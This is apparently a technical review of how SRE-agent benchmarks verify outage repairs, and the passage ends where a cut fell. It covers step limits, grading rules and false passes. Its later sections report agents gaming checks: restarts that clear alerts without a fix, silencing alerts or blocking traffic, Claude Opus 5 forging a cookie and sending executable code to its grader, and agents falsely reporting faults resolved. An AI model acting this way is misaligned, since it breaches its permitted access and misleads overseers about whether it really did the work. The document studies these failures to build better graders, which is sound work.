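In their early 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues varied AIOpsLab's step limit. ReAct and Flash did better with more steps, and Flash reached its best overall accuracy, 59%, at a limit of 20. Beyond five steps, GPT-3.5 used more tokens without improving. They concluded that agents soon stop benefiting from reading an error and trying again. Chen, Pan and colleagues later found a similar pattern for Stratus with GPT-4o on the same testbed. Stratus solved none of the problems with three steps and 54% with ten, and improved little after 15.

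These limits would be too tight for newer agents. In SREGym, agents ran about 19 to 28 read commands before first attempting a repair. A 20-step limit would have stopped many of them before they changed anything, and this would have looked like an inability to repair in the results.

Steps are also hard to compare across agents. AIOpsLab counts exchanges with the orchestrator, no matter how many times the agent queries its model between them. In SRE-Marathon, each call to Codex ends after 40 tool calls, but each call to Claude Code ends after 40 model calls. Both also stop at 150,000 tokens.

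Time is a more uniform measure, though it favours fast models. When a run in SREGym reaches the 1,800-second cap, Clark and colleagues count it as 1,800 seconds in the average. If they left such runs out, an agent that solved only the easy problems would look fast. Tian and colleagues do leave out failures. They report the median time for each stage only over the faults that reached it, so an agent's median time to locate a fault can be shorter than its median time to detect one.

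A tight time limit would particularly hurt agents that undo and retry. Stratus with GPT-4o solved nine of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems when it could retry, but only two when it had a single attempt. Retrying raised its average time from 73 seconds to 812. On ITBench it averaged 1,721 seconds, which is close to SREGym's time limit.

### Resets and running costs

After each live episode, the testbed has to restore everything before the next one can begin. If it missed damage from a failed repair, the next agent would have to deal with that damage too and might fail because of it. SRE-Marathon deliberately doesn't reset the system during a run. It removes the injected faults on schedule, but the agent's mistakes can accumulate, as they would in production.

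Chen, Pan and colleagues report that Stratus needs 15 to 20 machine hours to complete either AIOpsLab or ITBench. SREGym can take much longer. Clark and colleagues ran each of its 90 problems three times with noise and three times without, for a total of 540 runs per pairing of agent and model. If every run lasted the full 30 minutes, the agent's time alone would total 270 hours per pairing.

Testing on snapshots doesn't require a cluster, so most of the remaining cost is model fees. When ITBench-AA launched, Artificial Analysis reported fees of $0.14 to $5.38 per task, depending on the model.

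Tian and colleagues kept model fees below $8 per SRE-Marathon run, partly by using cheaper models instead of the most capable ones. Runs can last longer than the nominal 90 minutes because the next call to the agent waits while the testbed releases or withdraws a faulty update. Each application also needs a run in which no agent acts, because Tian and colleagues measure harm to users against what would have happened without intervention.

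## Checking that the service has recovered

An agent could pass the wrong-port problem by correcting the port, hiding the alert, or doing nothing, depending on what a testbed's mitigation check measures.

### Looking at the whole system

In AIOpsLab, Chen and colleagues check the whole system after a repair, including whether all services are running. Suppose an agent suspects the text service, scales it down to zero pods, sees no improvement, and then corrects the port on user-service without scaling the text service back up. A check of user-service alone would pass, even though nobody could publish a post.

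"Up and running" can mean several things. The easiest to check is the status that Kubernetes keeps for each pod. This works well when the fault assigns a pod to a machine that doesn't exist, because that pod never starts. But when the fault scales a deployment to zero, Kubernetes has as many pods as the deployment specifies and none of them is unhealthy, so the check must also compare the number of pods with the number there should be.

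Pod status can't be used to detect the wrong port, because the user-service pod runs normally throughout the outage. If the check only read pod status, an agent could pass by submitting without changing anything. The same is true of revoked database rights, since the database keeps running. To catch either fault, the check has to read the faulty setting or try to use the service.

AIOpsLab lets whoever defines a problem add tests to its evaluation, so one of those tests could try the service after the repair. In Chen and colleagues' port example, that test would have to send its own requests, because the traffic generator stops after ten seconds, well before most agents would finish a repair.

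A check at the end of an episode also misses damage that the agent caused and then undid. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* describes agent-breakage, a framework in which each scenario has one list of conditions that must hold at the end and another of conditions that must never occur during the run. An agent earns 0.30 of a point for meeting the first list and 0.20 for avoiding the second, and the other half of the point is for detection and diagnosis. An agent that repairs the fault but briefly breaks another service therefore loses part of its score, whereas a pass-or-fail rule would have to ignore the damage or reject the whole repair. However, an agent that does nothing can also earn the 0.20.

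### Clearing the alert

ITBench has the simplest rule of the four testbeds. Jha and colleagues define a scenario as

p = ⟨M, E, T, D⟩

M is the scenario's description, including the correct diagnosis and a list of plausible repair actions. E is the environment. T is the set of triggering events, which for an outage are alerts, such as "High error rate on service checkout" in Jha and colleagues' code repository. D is the desired outcome. For an outage, a mitigation achieves D and counts as correct if the alerts in T have cleared in E, even if the agent used none of the repair actions listed in M.

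The rule works for every fault that raises an alert, accepts any repair that clears the alert, and uses a signal that on-call engineers already rely on. Jha and colleagues also confirm that the expected alerts are firing before the agent starts, so an agent can't pass merely because the fault never raised an alert.

An error alert depends on the traffic and the alert rule as well as the service. If 30 out of 100 requests fail, a rule with a 10% error-rate threshold fires. Repairing the service clears the alert by lowering the error rate, but raising the threshold to 50% also clears it. Stopping the traffic may clear it too, because with no requests there is no error rate to compare with the threshold.

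Silencing an alert usually stops only the notifications, and the monitoring system continues to evaluate the rule, so a check that reads the rule's state would still find the alert firing. The check would find nothing if an agent had deleted the rule. A testbed could prevent this by denying agents access to the rules, but changing a rule is sometimes the right repair. In one of ITBench's two cloud-cost scenarios, the fault is an alert threshold set so low that it causes false alarms.

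In a short paper on a demonstration of SREGym, Clark and colleagues say that fixes that only suppress alerts are common in alert-driven benchmarks, and they give ITBench as their example. Most recorded cases involve restarting pods, which can clear an ITBench alert without correcting the defect.

Alerts can also clear briefly on their own because measurements in a live system fluctuate. Jha and colleagues therefore gave their own agent a "Wait" tool, which lets it pause and recheck the alerts. The tool isn't part of the pass condition, so another agent might submit when the alerts have cleared only temporarily.

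### Looking for the fault itself

For each problem in SREGym, Clark and colleagues write a mitigation check that runs when the agent submits its repair. The check tests whether the target fault is resolved and whether the system is healthy again. The evidence includes the share of user requests that succeed, the state of the application's processes, and the state of the Kubernetes cluster. The check doesn't use alerts, so hiding an alert doesn't help the agent pass.

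For the wrong-port fault, such a check could read the target port of user-service, look for unhealthy pods, and publish some test posts. The first step would catch an agent that left the wrong port in place, and the other two would catch one that corrected the port but broke something else.

Metastable failures show why a grader needs to check both the settings and whether the service works. In the hotel booking example, an agent might correct the short timeout and the 30 retries, but users still couldn't book a room if requests that had already piled up kept overloading the application. A drop in load could also let the application recover while the bad settings remain, and the next brief shortage of processing power could then start the overload again. Clark and colleagues argue that the check for such a problem must keep observing the system to tell a recovery from a relapse. In SREGym,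 one program schedules the faults, the noise and the check's measurements, so it can coordinate their timing.

This approach takes more work than reading alerts because each problem needs a check that suits its fault. SREGym's parts allow thousands more problems, but Clark and colleagues have validated only the 90 finished ones end to end.

The two SREGym papers describe the rule for passing slightly differently. The main paper requires that the fault be resolved and the system be healthy. The demonstration paper describes checks that the system is healthy "and/or" that the fault is gone. Under the looser wording, a check could test only the system's health and accept a workaround, or test only the fault and accept a repaired setting in a system that still doesn't work. A pass may therefore mean somewhat different things on different SREGym problems.

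### Requiring the agent to have caused the recovery

SRE-Marathon removes every fault on schedule, so if a healthy service were enough for a pass, an agent that slept through the run would get full marks for repair. Tian and colleagues therefore count a fault as repaired only if all of these hold:

- The agent made a change to a service in the fault's affected scope, meaning the target service and any others that the fault could reach through their dependencies.
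- The fault's own symptom check then returned to healthy and stayed there.
- The agent's change was complete before the testbed removed the fault.

The symptom check comes from the fault's entry in the catalogue and looks for that fault's effect. A general test of the shop could easily miss some of these effects. For example, a test purchase in dollars would succeed even if new code had left out another currency.

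If the agent corrects a fault before the symptom check has recorded a failure, the check can't show a recovery. In that case, Tian and colleagues inspect the artifact that caused the fault, such as an image or setting, and give credit if the agent has corrected it. They also count every injected fault in the score's denominator, including those whose symptoms vanished before the next measurement.

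This makes the rule stricter in one respect when the symptom check never recorded a failure, because the artifact itself must then be correct. If the check did record a failure, the agent only has to keep the symptom from returning. It could pass without fixing the faulty artifact, for example with a restart that suppresses the symptom until the scheduled cleanup.

The first condition shows that the agent acted on a relevant service, but not that its action caused the recovery. One fault's scope often includes several services, and about six faults are active at once, so a change meant for one fault can also count as an action on another. If the second fault's symptom stops at about that time, the agent could get credit by luck. Requiring the symptom to stay away makes this less likely.

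Tian and colleagues score the runs afterwards from sealed recordings of the alerts, telemetry and actions. If somebody finds a mistake in the repair rule, they can correct it and rescore the old runs. A check that runs only as a live test is harder to correct because the system it tested no longer exists.

### Combining three weak signals

An agent also has to decide for itself when a repair has worked, because otherwise it wouldn't know when to stop. Chen, Pan and colleagues built Stratus to combine three checks, which they call weak oracles because each sees only part of the system's health:

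- **Alerts.** The alert that reported the failure has cleared.
- **User requests.** Requests succeed, with no responses in the 400s or 500s, the two groups of codes that web servers use for errors.
- **System health.** Components such as pods and storage volumes are in a healthy state.

Stratus stops only when all three checks pass. Each check can catch problems that another misses. A wrong port setting leaves every component healthy but makes requests fail. A crashed monitoring pod doesn't affect users, but the component check finds it. Alerts can catch problems that the other two checks don't measure directly, such as a queue that keeps growing.

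The combination helps less when the signals share a source. An alert on the error rate and a count of failed requests both depend on the same traffic, so stopping the traffic can satisfy both. The request check can also be too strict. HTTP status codes in the 400s mean the request was at fault, and a healthy site should return one when somebody types the wrong password or asks for a deleted post. If the traffic includes such requests, a check that allows no codes in the 400s will never pass.

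Stratus uses similar measurements to decide whether to undo a repair. It computes a severity score, μ, as a weighted sum of alerts, service-level violations (failures to meet a promised level of service) and unhealthy nodes (the machines that run the pods). A completely unavailable system has infinite severity. Stratus keeps a repair attempt if severity is no higher afterwards than it was before.

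This constructed example applies the formula to the wrong-port fault, with all three weights set to 1. The fault sets off four alerts, because the services that call user-service also report errors, and it violates one service-level agreement.

| State of the system | Alerts | Violations | Unhealthy nodes | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| All four alerts silenced | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
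| Port corrected, moments ago | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Port corrected, ten minutes ago | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Silencing the alerts lowers severity from 5 to 1, although users are no better off. Different weights wouldn't solve this, because each silenced alert lowers severity by the weight on alerts, which is always greater than zero. Stratus would keep the change, but it would also keep working on the outage because its request check would still fail.

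The third row shows the opposite problem. The agent has corrected the port and restarted two of the calling services. Users can post again, but the four old alerts haven't cleared yet and the restarts have set off two new ones. If Stratus measured severity then, the result would be up from 5 to 6, and Stratus would undo a correct repair.

Chen, Pan and colleagues allow for temporary rises in severity by comparing only the states before and after a whole sequence of commands. In one of their examples, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so Stratus keeps the change. However, the final measurement can still come too early.

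Stratus also accepts an action if severity stays the same, so it keeps actions that are harmless but useless. For example, restarting the user-service pod would leave severity at 5 once the pod was running again.

### Five responses to the wrong port

The next table is also a constructed example. The injector has changed the target port of user-service from 9090 to 9999, and an error-rate alert is firing. An agent with all the permissions it needs responds in one of five ways, and the system then has time to settle:

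- **Restart the pod.** The agent restarts user-service.
- **Silence the alert.** It disables the alert rule, so that neither the notification nor the alert itself appears.
- **Stop the traffic.** It blocks requests before they reach the site and leaves all the pods running.
- **Route around the service.** It creates a second network name for the same pod, with the right port, and points every caller to the new name.
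- **Correct the port.** It sets 9999 back to 9090.

| Response | Alert cleared | Pods healthy | No error responses recorded | Test post from inside succeeds | Target port is 9090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Restart the pod | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Silence the alert | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stop the traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Route around the service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
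| Correct the port | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A check of pod status accepts every row, including the one where the agent does nothing. ITBench's rule rejects the restart but would accept the other four responses. Restarting fails here only because the wrong number is in the Kubernetes configuration, outside the pod. A restart could clear a fault inside the pod.

Stratus's three checks reject the silenced alert. Whether they reject the stopped traffic depends on how they test user requests. A search for errors in recorded traffic finds none, so the checks pass, but an attempt to publish a post fails because user-service still can't receive the call.

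Stopping the traffic can also distort a measure of harm. Tian and colleagues calculate how much user traffic a run degrades as

D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} · q(t) dt

where e(t) is the fraction of requests that fail at time t, ℓ(t) is the fraction that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and q(t) is the number of requests per second at the service where users enter the site. The minimum keeps the combined fraction from exceeding 1. Suppose that 100 requests arrive each second and 30% fail. Over five minutes, D is 0.3 × 100 × 300, or 9,000 degraded requests. A correct repair after one minute reduces this to 1,800. Blocking all traffic after one minute also gives 1,800, because the entry service records no requests from then on, although 24,000 attempts to use the site get no answer during the other four minutes. SRE-Marathon reports this measure separately and doesn't use it to decide whether a fault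 is repaired.

Routing around the service is harder to judge. Users can post again, and every test of the running site passes, so it succeeds as a mitigation. Chen, Pan and colleagues give a similar example of good mitigation, in which work is moved off a faulty machine without finding out which part is broken. But the wrong port is still there, and any program that uses the old name will fail. The response would probably pass under SRE-Marathon's rule, since the agent changed affected services and the symptom stopped. It would fail under SREGym's rule if "resolved" means that the original setting is right. The correct verdict depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure restored service for users or repair of the underlying fault.

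### Correct repairs that fail the check

A check can also reject a repair that worked. These false failures make an agent look worse than it is, and they are easy to overlook because people are less likely to question a failed episode than a surprising success.

#### The check expects one particular repair

An agent could solve the port problem by making user-service listen on 9999. Traffic would reach the program again, but a check that looks for the number 9090 would fail this repair. A better check would compare the target port with the port the program listens on. It would accept both repairs and still reject a restart.

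Broad checks can cause false failures too. In the SREGym problem that combines a wrong port with a monitoring pod that can't start, an agent might restore the site for users and leave the monitoring pod for later. A pass-or-fail check that requires every pod to run would give this agent the same score as an agent that did nothing. Failing the first agent is reasonable if the task was to repair both faults, but not if the task was to end the outage.

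#### The service recovers too slowly

Alerts often average over several minutes, so they can continue to fire after the service is healthy. In a real incident that Jha and colleagues used as a model for ITBench scenarios, the alerts fired when more than 1% of a service's requests had failed over the last ten minutes. Suppose that traffic is steady and 5% of requests fail until the agent repairs the fault. After t minutes, the average over the last ten is

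5% × (10 − t) / 10

which doesn't fall to 1% until t = 8. A grader who read this alert less than eight minutes after a perfect repair would record a failure. An agent can avoid this by waiting before it submits, but then it needs enough time and some idea of how the alert works.

SRE-Marathon leaves even less time. If a fault begins just after one call to the agent has started, the next call can be 120 seconds away and can last 110 seconds, so a change made at the end of it comes 230 seconds after the fault began. The shortest faults last about 240 seconds, which gives the change roughly ten seconds to take effect. Writing and building a code patch can easily take longer.

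Tian and colleagues have a good reason to give no credit for repairs after the cleanup, because they could no longer tell whether the agent or the testbed had ended the failure. But this makes their repair rate a measure of speed as well as skill. An agent that finds the right patch in 15 minutes would be useful in many real outages, but here it gets no repair credit, just like an agent that never finds one.

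#### The measurement is unreliable

A test request can fail even when the service is healthy, for instance because a packet was lost. Suppose 1% of test requests fail this way, independently, and a check requires all 30 of its requests to succeed. A healthy service then passes with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so the check wrongly rejects about one good repair in four.

Tolerating a few failures fixes this but lets more bad repairs through:

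| Rule for 30 test requests | Healthy service (1% fail) passes | Faulty service (5% fail) passes |
|---|---|---|
| All must succeed | 74% | 21% |
| Up to two may fail | 99.7% | 81% |

More requests would separate the two services better, but they take time or add load. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but in practice they often come in bursts.

Agent-breakage lets scenario writers require that a condition hold continuously for a set period. This prevents an agent from passing because of a momentary recovery, but one bad reading during the period counts against the agent.

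SREGym's noise could cause such readings if it continues during the check, but the results give some evidence that it doesn't often cause false failures. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 75.6% of mitigation checks without noise and 76.3% with it. Frequent false failures should have lowered that rate. Stratus, using the same model, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, but the same checks graded both agents, so the drop was probably due more to noise's effect on Stratus than to its effect on the checks.

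Sometimes the check has no measurement because the monitoring system can't be reached. Counting this as a failure penalizes the agent for a fault in the testbed. Agent-breakage has an option to count an unreachable source as a pass, which removes the false failure but may create a false pass. It also labels a run "framework-error" if the testbed broke before the agent could act, and excludes those runs from any claim about the agent's ability.

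When the grader can't check whether the service recovered, leaving the run out is usually the fairest choice, as long as the agent didn't cause the problem. An agent with broad access to the cluster might shut down the monitoring system by mistake, and discarding that run would remove evidence of serious damage. The grader therefore needs a record of who stopped the monitoring and when.

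## Restarts, silenced alerts and other fixes that leave the fault in place

Restarting a failing pod is often the first thing an engineer or an agent tries in an outage. Restarts also produced the best-documented false passes in these testbeds, which Stratus reports in its own results.

### Eight restarts in ITBench

Chen, Pan and colleagues ran Stratus with GPT-4o on 18 of ITBench's repair problems in 2025, and it passed nine, or 50%. IBM's own agent, also using GPT-4o, had passed 9.2% in IBM's tests, so Stratus looked more than five times as good.

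In the agents' recorded steps for eight of the nine problems, Stratus tended to restart the failing pods one by one, which ended the outage. The injected faults disappeared after a restart because the injector could no longer identify the original pod.

When an agent deletes a pod, Kubernetes replaces it with one under a new name. If a fault injector was disrupting the network connections of only the deleted pod, the fault doesn't affect the replacement. Requests succeed, the alert clears, and ITBench records a pass.

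Stratus's attempts on these eight problems were fairly messy, and nothing here suggests that it set out to cheat. About 15% of its repair actions deleted pods that Kubernetes then recreated. Another 44% of its state-changing commands were mistakes that it corrected on the next attempt, such as pointing a deployment at an image whose name the model had made up. The rest were restarts and redeployments, and restarting was what worked.

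Without those eight passes, Stratus scores 1 out of 18, or 5.6%, which is lower than the 9.2% for IBM's agent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Stratus, because it stopped looking once a restart had worked and might otherwise have found a real repair. Its one remaining pass is therefore best treated as a lower bound on what it could repair. The score for IBM's agent may include restarts too.

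The same agent and model produced much better fixes on AIOpsLab. Chen, Pan and colleagues also inspected its nine successes there and found that each had dealt with the root cause or the condition that triggered the failure. In one problem, a service was configured to run the wrong program file. Every pod looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. Stratus found the wrong file name and corrected the deployment, after which all 120 requests succeeded. A restart would not have helped, because the new pod would have run the same wrong file.

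In an experiment that disabled Stratus's undo function but let it keep retrying, its successes fell from nine to three out of 13 on AIOpsLab but stayed at nine out of 18 on ITBench. Undo matters when a failed repair leaves damage behind, and a restart seldom does. If a feature matters a lot on one benchmark and makes no difference on another, it's worth checking whether the passes on the second are real repairs.

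### Did the fault go away, or only the alert?

In SREGym, Clark and colleagues later cited the Stratus result as a warning about reward hacking. In their summary, a generic loop that restarts pods can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench problems because it clears the alert without fixing the defect. Clark and Su, who are listed first on SREGym, were also lead authors on the Stratus paper. But their summary differs in emphasis from that paper, and the difference matters for anyone trying to prevent passes that leave the defect in place.

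If the injector lost track of the pod, the fault really was gone. The service worked for users again, and a check that sent requests, inspected every pod and searched for the fault would have passed too. The testbed's builders therefore have to change how they inject the fault, because a better check wouldn't help.

If a restart clears the alert but leaves the defect in place, the injection may be fine and the check is flawed. The builders need to look for the defect directly or watch the service long enough to see the failure return.

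The Stratus paper supports the first explanation more strongly, because its appendix describes the restarts and redeployments as removing the underlying fault directly. The same passage says that ITBench grades mainly on whether alerts are absent, which is probably where the later summary comes from. Clark and colleagues recommend checking the live system instead of alerts, but on this reading such checks alone would have accepted all eight restarts. Their other recommendation, to inject real defects instead of symptoms, would have done more to prevent them.

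The two problems can also occur together. ITBench (Jha et al.) includes faults such as a wrong image, a reduced memory limit and a memory leak. A restart would leave all three in place. If the deployment has a wrong image or a low memory limit, the alert should soon return, but with a leak it might stay clear for some time.

### When a restart is the right repair

Graders have good reason to accept restarts. Chen, Pan and colleagues argue that mitigation needn't wait for a root cause, and they count rebooting a faulty program as valid mitigation. Google also includes restarts in its short list of standard mitigations.

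ITBench's pass condition fits this view. Stratus cleared the alerts, which is what the benchmark asked.

A testbed score is useful if an agent that passes would also cope with the same fault in production. A restart can pass on the testbed because the injector loses track of the pod, but production has no injector. If a bad configuration file were corrupting the traffic there, the new pod would read the same file and fail again. Chen, Pan and colleagues themselves warn that restarting may not work in reality, especially against persistent faults such as misconfigurations and defective hardware.

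Whether a restart is a repair depends on where the fault is:

| Fault | What happens after a restart | Is a restart enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A program is stuck after a brief network problem | It starts clean and reconnects | Yes |
| The deployment names a wrong image or port | The new pod gets the same wrong value | No, and the failure continues |
| A program leaks memory | Memory use drops, then climbs again | Only for a while |
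| A disk has unreadable areas | The database may start, then crash at the next bad read | No, unless it moves to another disk |
| Retries keep an application overloaded | The backlog disappears | Only if the agent also corrects the settings behind it |

Memory leaks are the hardest of these to grade. If a service has 600 MB of spare memory and leaks 10 MB a minute, it runs for an hour after each restart, so a check will pass even thirty minutes later. Restarting the service at night is a good response if the engineer also reports the leak and leaves the patch for the morning. An agent that restarts it and reports the problem solved has stopped the harm for only an hour and may have delayed the real repair.

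In SREGym's bad-disk problem, the read errors are intermittent, so a database can come back after a restart only because its next few reads succeed. This would look like a recovery to an agent that blamed the application for the crash, as the tested agents did.

For overloads, a restart is part of the intended repair, along with correcting a bad setting and lifting a resource limit. Clark and colleagues report that agents occasionally restored the service by correcting the setting and restarting. Since no agent identified both causes, the limit probably stayed in place in those runs. If so, the system passed even a check designed around the fault while it could still become overloaded again.

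Penalising every restart would therefore be a mistake, and it would also penalise a large part of what agents do. In SREGym, between 29% and 40% of the state-changing cluster commands from Claude Code and Codex were "rollout" commands, which Clark and colleagues describe as restarting deployments. Some of these restarts may have followed a configuration change, since a program often has to restart before it uses a new value. It is fairer to record mitigation and repair separately, and to give full credit for a restart only when it removes the fault.

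### Silenced alerts, missing traffic and exposed injectors

The eight restarts were observed. The way a testbed works also makes it possible to pass in several other ways without fixing the fault, but there is weaker evidence that agents do so.

#### Alerts

An agent could meet ITBench's pass condition by deleting an alert rule or raising its threshold. Unlike the evidence on restarts, though, the evidence on alert suppression is mostly about what the grading rules would allow.

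Tian and colleagues give agents no tool that can change an alert rule in SRE-Marathon, so it is only mildly reassuring that no agent tried to edit the rules. A more capable agent with full access to the monitoring system might behave differently.

#### Traffic

An agent can also end an error alert by removing the requests that produce the errors. SRE-Marathon's alert rules on the share of failed requests apply only above a minimum request rate, so they would stop firing if an agent blocked the traffic. Another rule fires when a deployment should have pods and none is available. Scaling the deployment to zero would clear that alert, because the deployment is then not supposed to have any pods. SRE-Marathon's alert rules come from 18 templates, none of which fires when traffic disappears.

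Neither move would earn repair credit in SRE-Marathon, where each fault has its own symptom check. A testbed that combined these alert rules with ITBench's pass condition could accept both.

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) designed the checks in *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark of 20 repair tasks on live applications, to stop shortcuts that leave the fault in place. One such shortcut is to flush a queue, deleting the jobs waiting in it. The queue length returns to normal, but the users' jobs are lost. Another is to give a program far more permissions than it needs instead of restoring the one that is missing. They do not report how many agents tried each shortcut.

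They do report some deliberate gaming. They asked language models to read the records of their runs and flag suspicious behaviour. The most serious category covers agents that devise a way to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair, for example by substituting a temporary recovery for a durable fix. Four judges all scored the same 2,272 runs, and their results differ widely:

| Judge | Runs in the most serious category | Runs flagged at all |
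|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 15.0% |

Some agents have probably done this, but the figures are too inconsistent to show how often. The lower category is also very broad. It includes agents that looked for solution files, and much of the flagged behaviour had no effect on the result.

#### Injectors and graders

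Clark and colleagues present the exposed injector pods in AIOpsLab and ITBench as a design weakness, but they don't describe an agent that exploited it.

An agent might remove the fault injector without meaning to cheat, because the injector can look to the agent like any other cause of an outage. In one SREGym run, the fault was the setting that makes programs clear out unused memory too often. The agent noticed an unexplained delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that somebody had used netem, a Linux tool for simulating slow networks, to add 150 milliseconds in each direction. It proposed removing the netem rule, which didn't exist. If the testbed had used netem, removing the rule would have ended the outage.

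Fu and colleagues observed a more serious case in an early version of their tasks, in which Claude Opus 5 gained the ability to run its own code on the pod that graded it. It wrote a program, packed it in a Python format that can execute code when opened, forged a cookie, and sent the package to the grader, which opened it automatically. Fu and colleagues blame their own setup, because they had left out information the agent needed to submit its work. The agent attacked a grader, not an injector, but the case shows that a capable agent may attack the testbed itself when the intended task is blocked.

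### How retries raise the risk

Retrying is useful in real outages and accounts for much of Stratus's success on AIOpsLab. But when the check is imperfect, each new attempt is another chance for a wrong repair to pass.

Suppose that an agent can't find the real repair, and that the check accepts each wrong attempt 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in n attempts is

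1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

For ten attempts this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Stratus's retry limit allows exactly ten. The risk grows quickly even when the check is fairly good:

| Wrong attempts accepted | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |

The calculation assumes that the agent can tell when the check would accept its fix. This is largely true in ITBench, where the agent can read the alerts that decide the grade and keep working until they clear. If the check is hidden and the agent gets only one submission, it can still retry before submitting, but it has to use other evidence to decide when to stop. Retrying then does less to favor fixes that the grader wrongly accepts, although it can still favor them if the agent and the grader rely on similar signals.

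Assuming independence is also a simplification, because wrong attempts may pass a check easily on some problems and never on others. If they pass 10% of the time on half of the problems and never on the rest, the average is still 5%, but ten wrong attempts produce at least one false pass on only about 33% of problems.

Restarting pods one by one is more likely to remove the fault by luck than guessing independently each time, because the agent never restarts the same pod twice. If each of Astronomy Shop's 20 services had one pod, and restarting one of them removed the fault, a randomly chosen pod would be the right one 5% of the time. Ten independent guesses would succeed 40% of the time, but restarting ten different pods would succeed 50% of the time. Restarting all 20 would always work, even if the agent learned nothing about the fault.

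Stratus passed two of the 18 ITBench problems with a single attempt and nine when it could retry. Eight of those nine passes came from restarts, so restarts must account for nearly all of the gain.

Agents can also report a fix after a single check that happens to pass. Fu and colleagues changed one task so that an outside process reapplied a database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault after a test write happened to succeed just before the fault returned. The grader rejected all 11 reports because it monitored the service for longer than one write. Fu and colleagues interpret the reports as overconfidence, since the agents hadn't seen the fault persist before reporting.

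### Matching defences to routes

Each route needs its own defence, and most defences leave something open:

| Route to a false pass | Defence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A restart removes the injected fault | Put the fault where new pods will pick it up | Faults that the injector can't place there |
| A restart hides the fault for a while | Keep traffic running, then restart the service or repeat the trigger | A leak slower than the observation period |
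| The agent silences or loosens an alert | Check the live service and protect the monitoring | Faults that the live check doesn't cover |
| The agent removes the traffic | Send separate test requests and count missing answers as failures | Features that the requests don't use |
| The agent disables the injector or grader | Run both where the agent can't see or reach them | Mistakes in the separation |

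#### Faults that survive a restart

Restarting a pod does not fix a wrong image name in its deployment, because the new pod starts from the same deployment. Restarts also do not fix a bad setting in a shared configuration file, or a missing user in a database that keeps its data on disk. Before releasing a problem, a builder can check that the fault survives restarts by injecting it, restarting every pod and confirming that the failure returns.

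A persistent fault should remain until someone repairs it and should not return afterward. Having the injector reapply the fault is a poor substitute. In the altered database task, no repair could last, and the only real way to end the fault was to stop the process causing it.

Some problems should still have faults that a restart fixes, because such faults occur in production. The builder needs to label these problems so that passing one doesn't count as evidence that the agent can correct a configuration.

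#### Live checks and a restart by the grader

Fu and colleagues' grader first stops the agent, so that it can't keep the service going by hand, then measures errors, delays and completed work for 180 seconds under continuing traffic. The grader also restarts the affected service or repeats the event that triggered the fault, and checks that the repair is still in place. In 782 of the 1,948 failed runs, the change was in place when the agent declared the task complete but didn't last through a restart or the next trigger. A grader that checked only then could have passed many of them, although some also failed for other reasons.

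Under SRE-Marathon's repair rule, an agent similarly gets no credit for restarting a service if the symptom returns while the fault is still active.

#### Monitoring and injectors out of reach

In *Incident-Arena*, agents can query metrics and logs but can't change them, and an agent fails the task if evidence is missing or malformed. An agent therefore gains nothing by shutting down the monitoring, but one that made a good repair could also fail if the monitoring broke for another reason.

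Read-only monitoring doesn't suit a problem whose fault is an alert threshold, because the agent has to edit the threshold to fix it. In that case, the grader can keep a second copy of the other alert rules where the agent can't edit it.

Clark and colleagues hide SREGym's injection system behind a proxy that filters what the agent can see of the cluster. Tian and colleagues run their chaos tools in a hidden section of the cluster and remove the testbed's own signals from the telemetry. Testbeds also have to restrict the agent's permissions and network connections, because the agent may still be able to send requests to a component it can't see, as the attack on the grader showed.

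Instructions are a weaker defence. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that set up software projects and sometimes made their own replacements for missing components so that the tests passed. Telling them not to do this reduced the behaviour but didn't prevent it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small and the task was different, but the result is a reason not to rely on a prompt instruction against silencing alerts.

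#### A script that restarts everything

The easiest way to test a whole benchmark is to run a script that restarts every pod, waits and submits, without using a model or diagnosing anything. The script should score close to zero on problems whose faults are meant to persist after a restart, and any of these problems it passes should be reviewed.

If Clark and colleagues are right about the restart loop, such a script would have passed at least 8 of the 18 ITBench problems (44%). Stratus's 50% would have looked far less impressive beside that score, and readers could have seen the problem without reading the agent's steps.

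Fu and colleagues already run two controls on each of their 20 tasks. A scripted correct repair has to pass, and an agent that does nothing has to fail. Both controls gave the right result on every task. But a do-nothing control wouldn't have exposed the ITBench restarts, because those faults stayed in place until somebody touched the pods.

Tian and colleagues come closer with Runbook, a script that responds to each type of alert with a fixed action. It restarts pods after most pod failures, rolls back after errors or delays, and adds capacity when a deployment is short of pods. Runbook repaired only 2.4% of the faults, which suggests that acting without a diagnosis scores poorly in SRE-Marathon. However, no AI agent in the comparison repaired a larger share, so the task may be too hard or too short for anyone to pass. Runbook's low score would be stronger evidence if capable agents had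 scored much higher on the same problems. Runbook also includes rollbacks, which are the correct repair for many of the faulty updates, so its score doesn't show what restarts alone would achieve.

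## Fixes that pass the check but would fail in production

An engineer may reject a repair even if it corrects the right setting and restores the service. The outage may return at the next busy hour, or the next software release may reverse the change. The repair may also have broken another service, weakened security or destroyed data. A mitigation check that runs for a few minutes on a lightly loaded test system can easily miss any of these problems.

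### Relapse under load or over time

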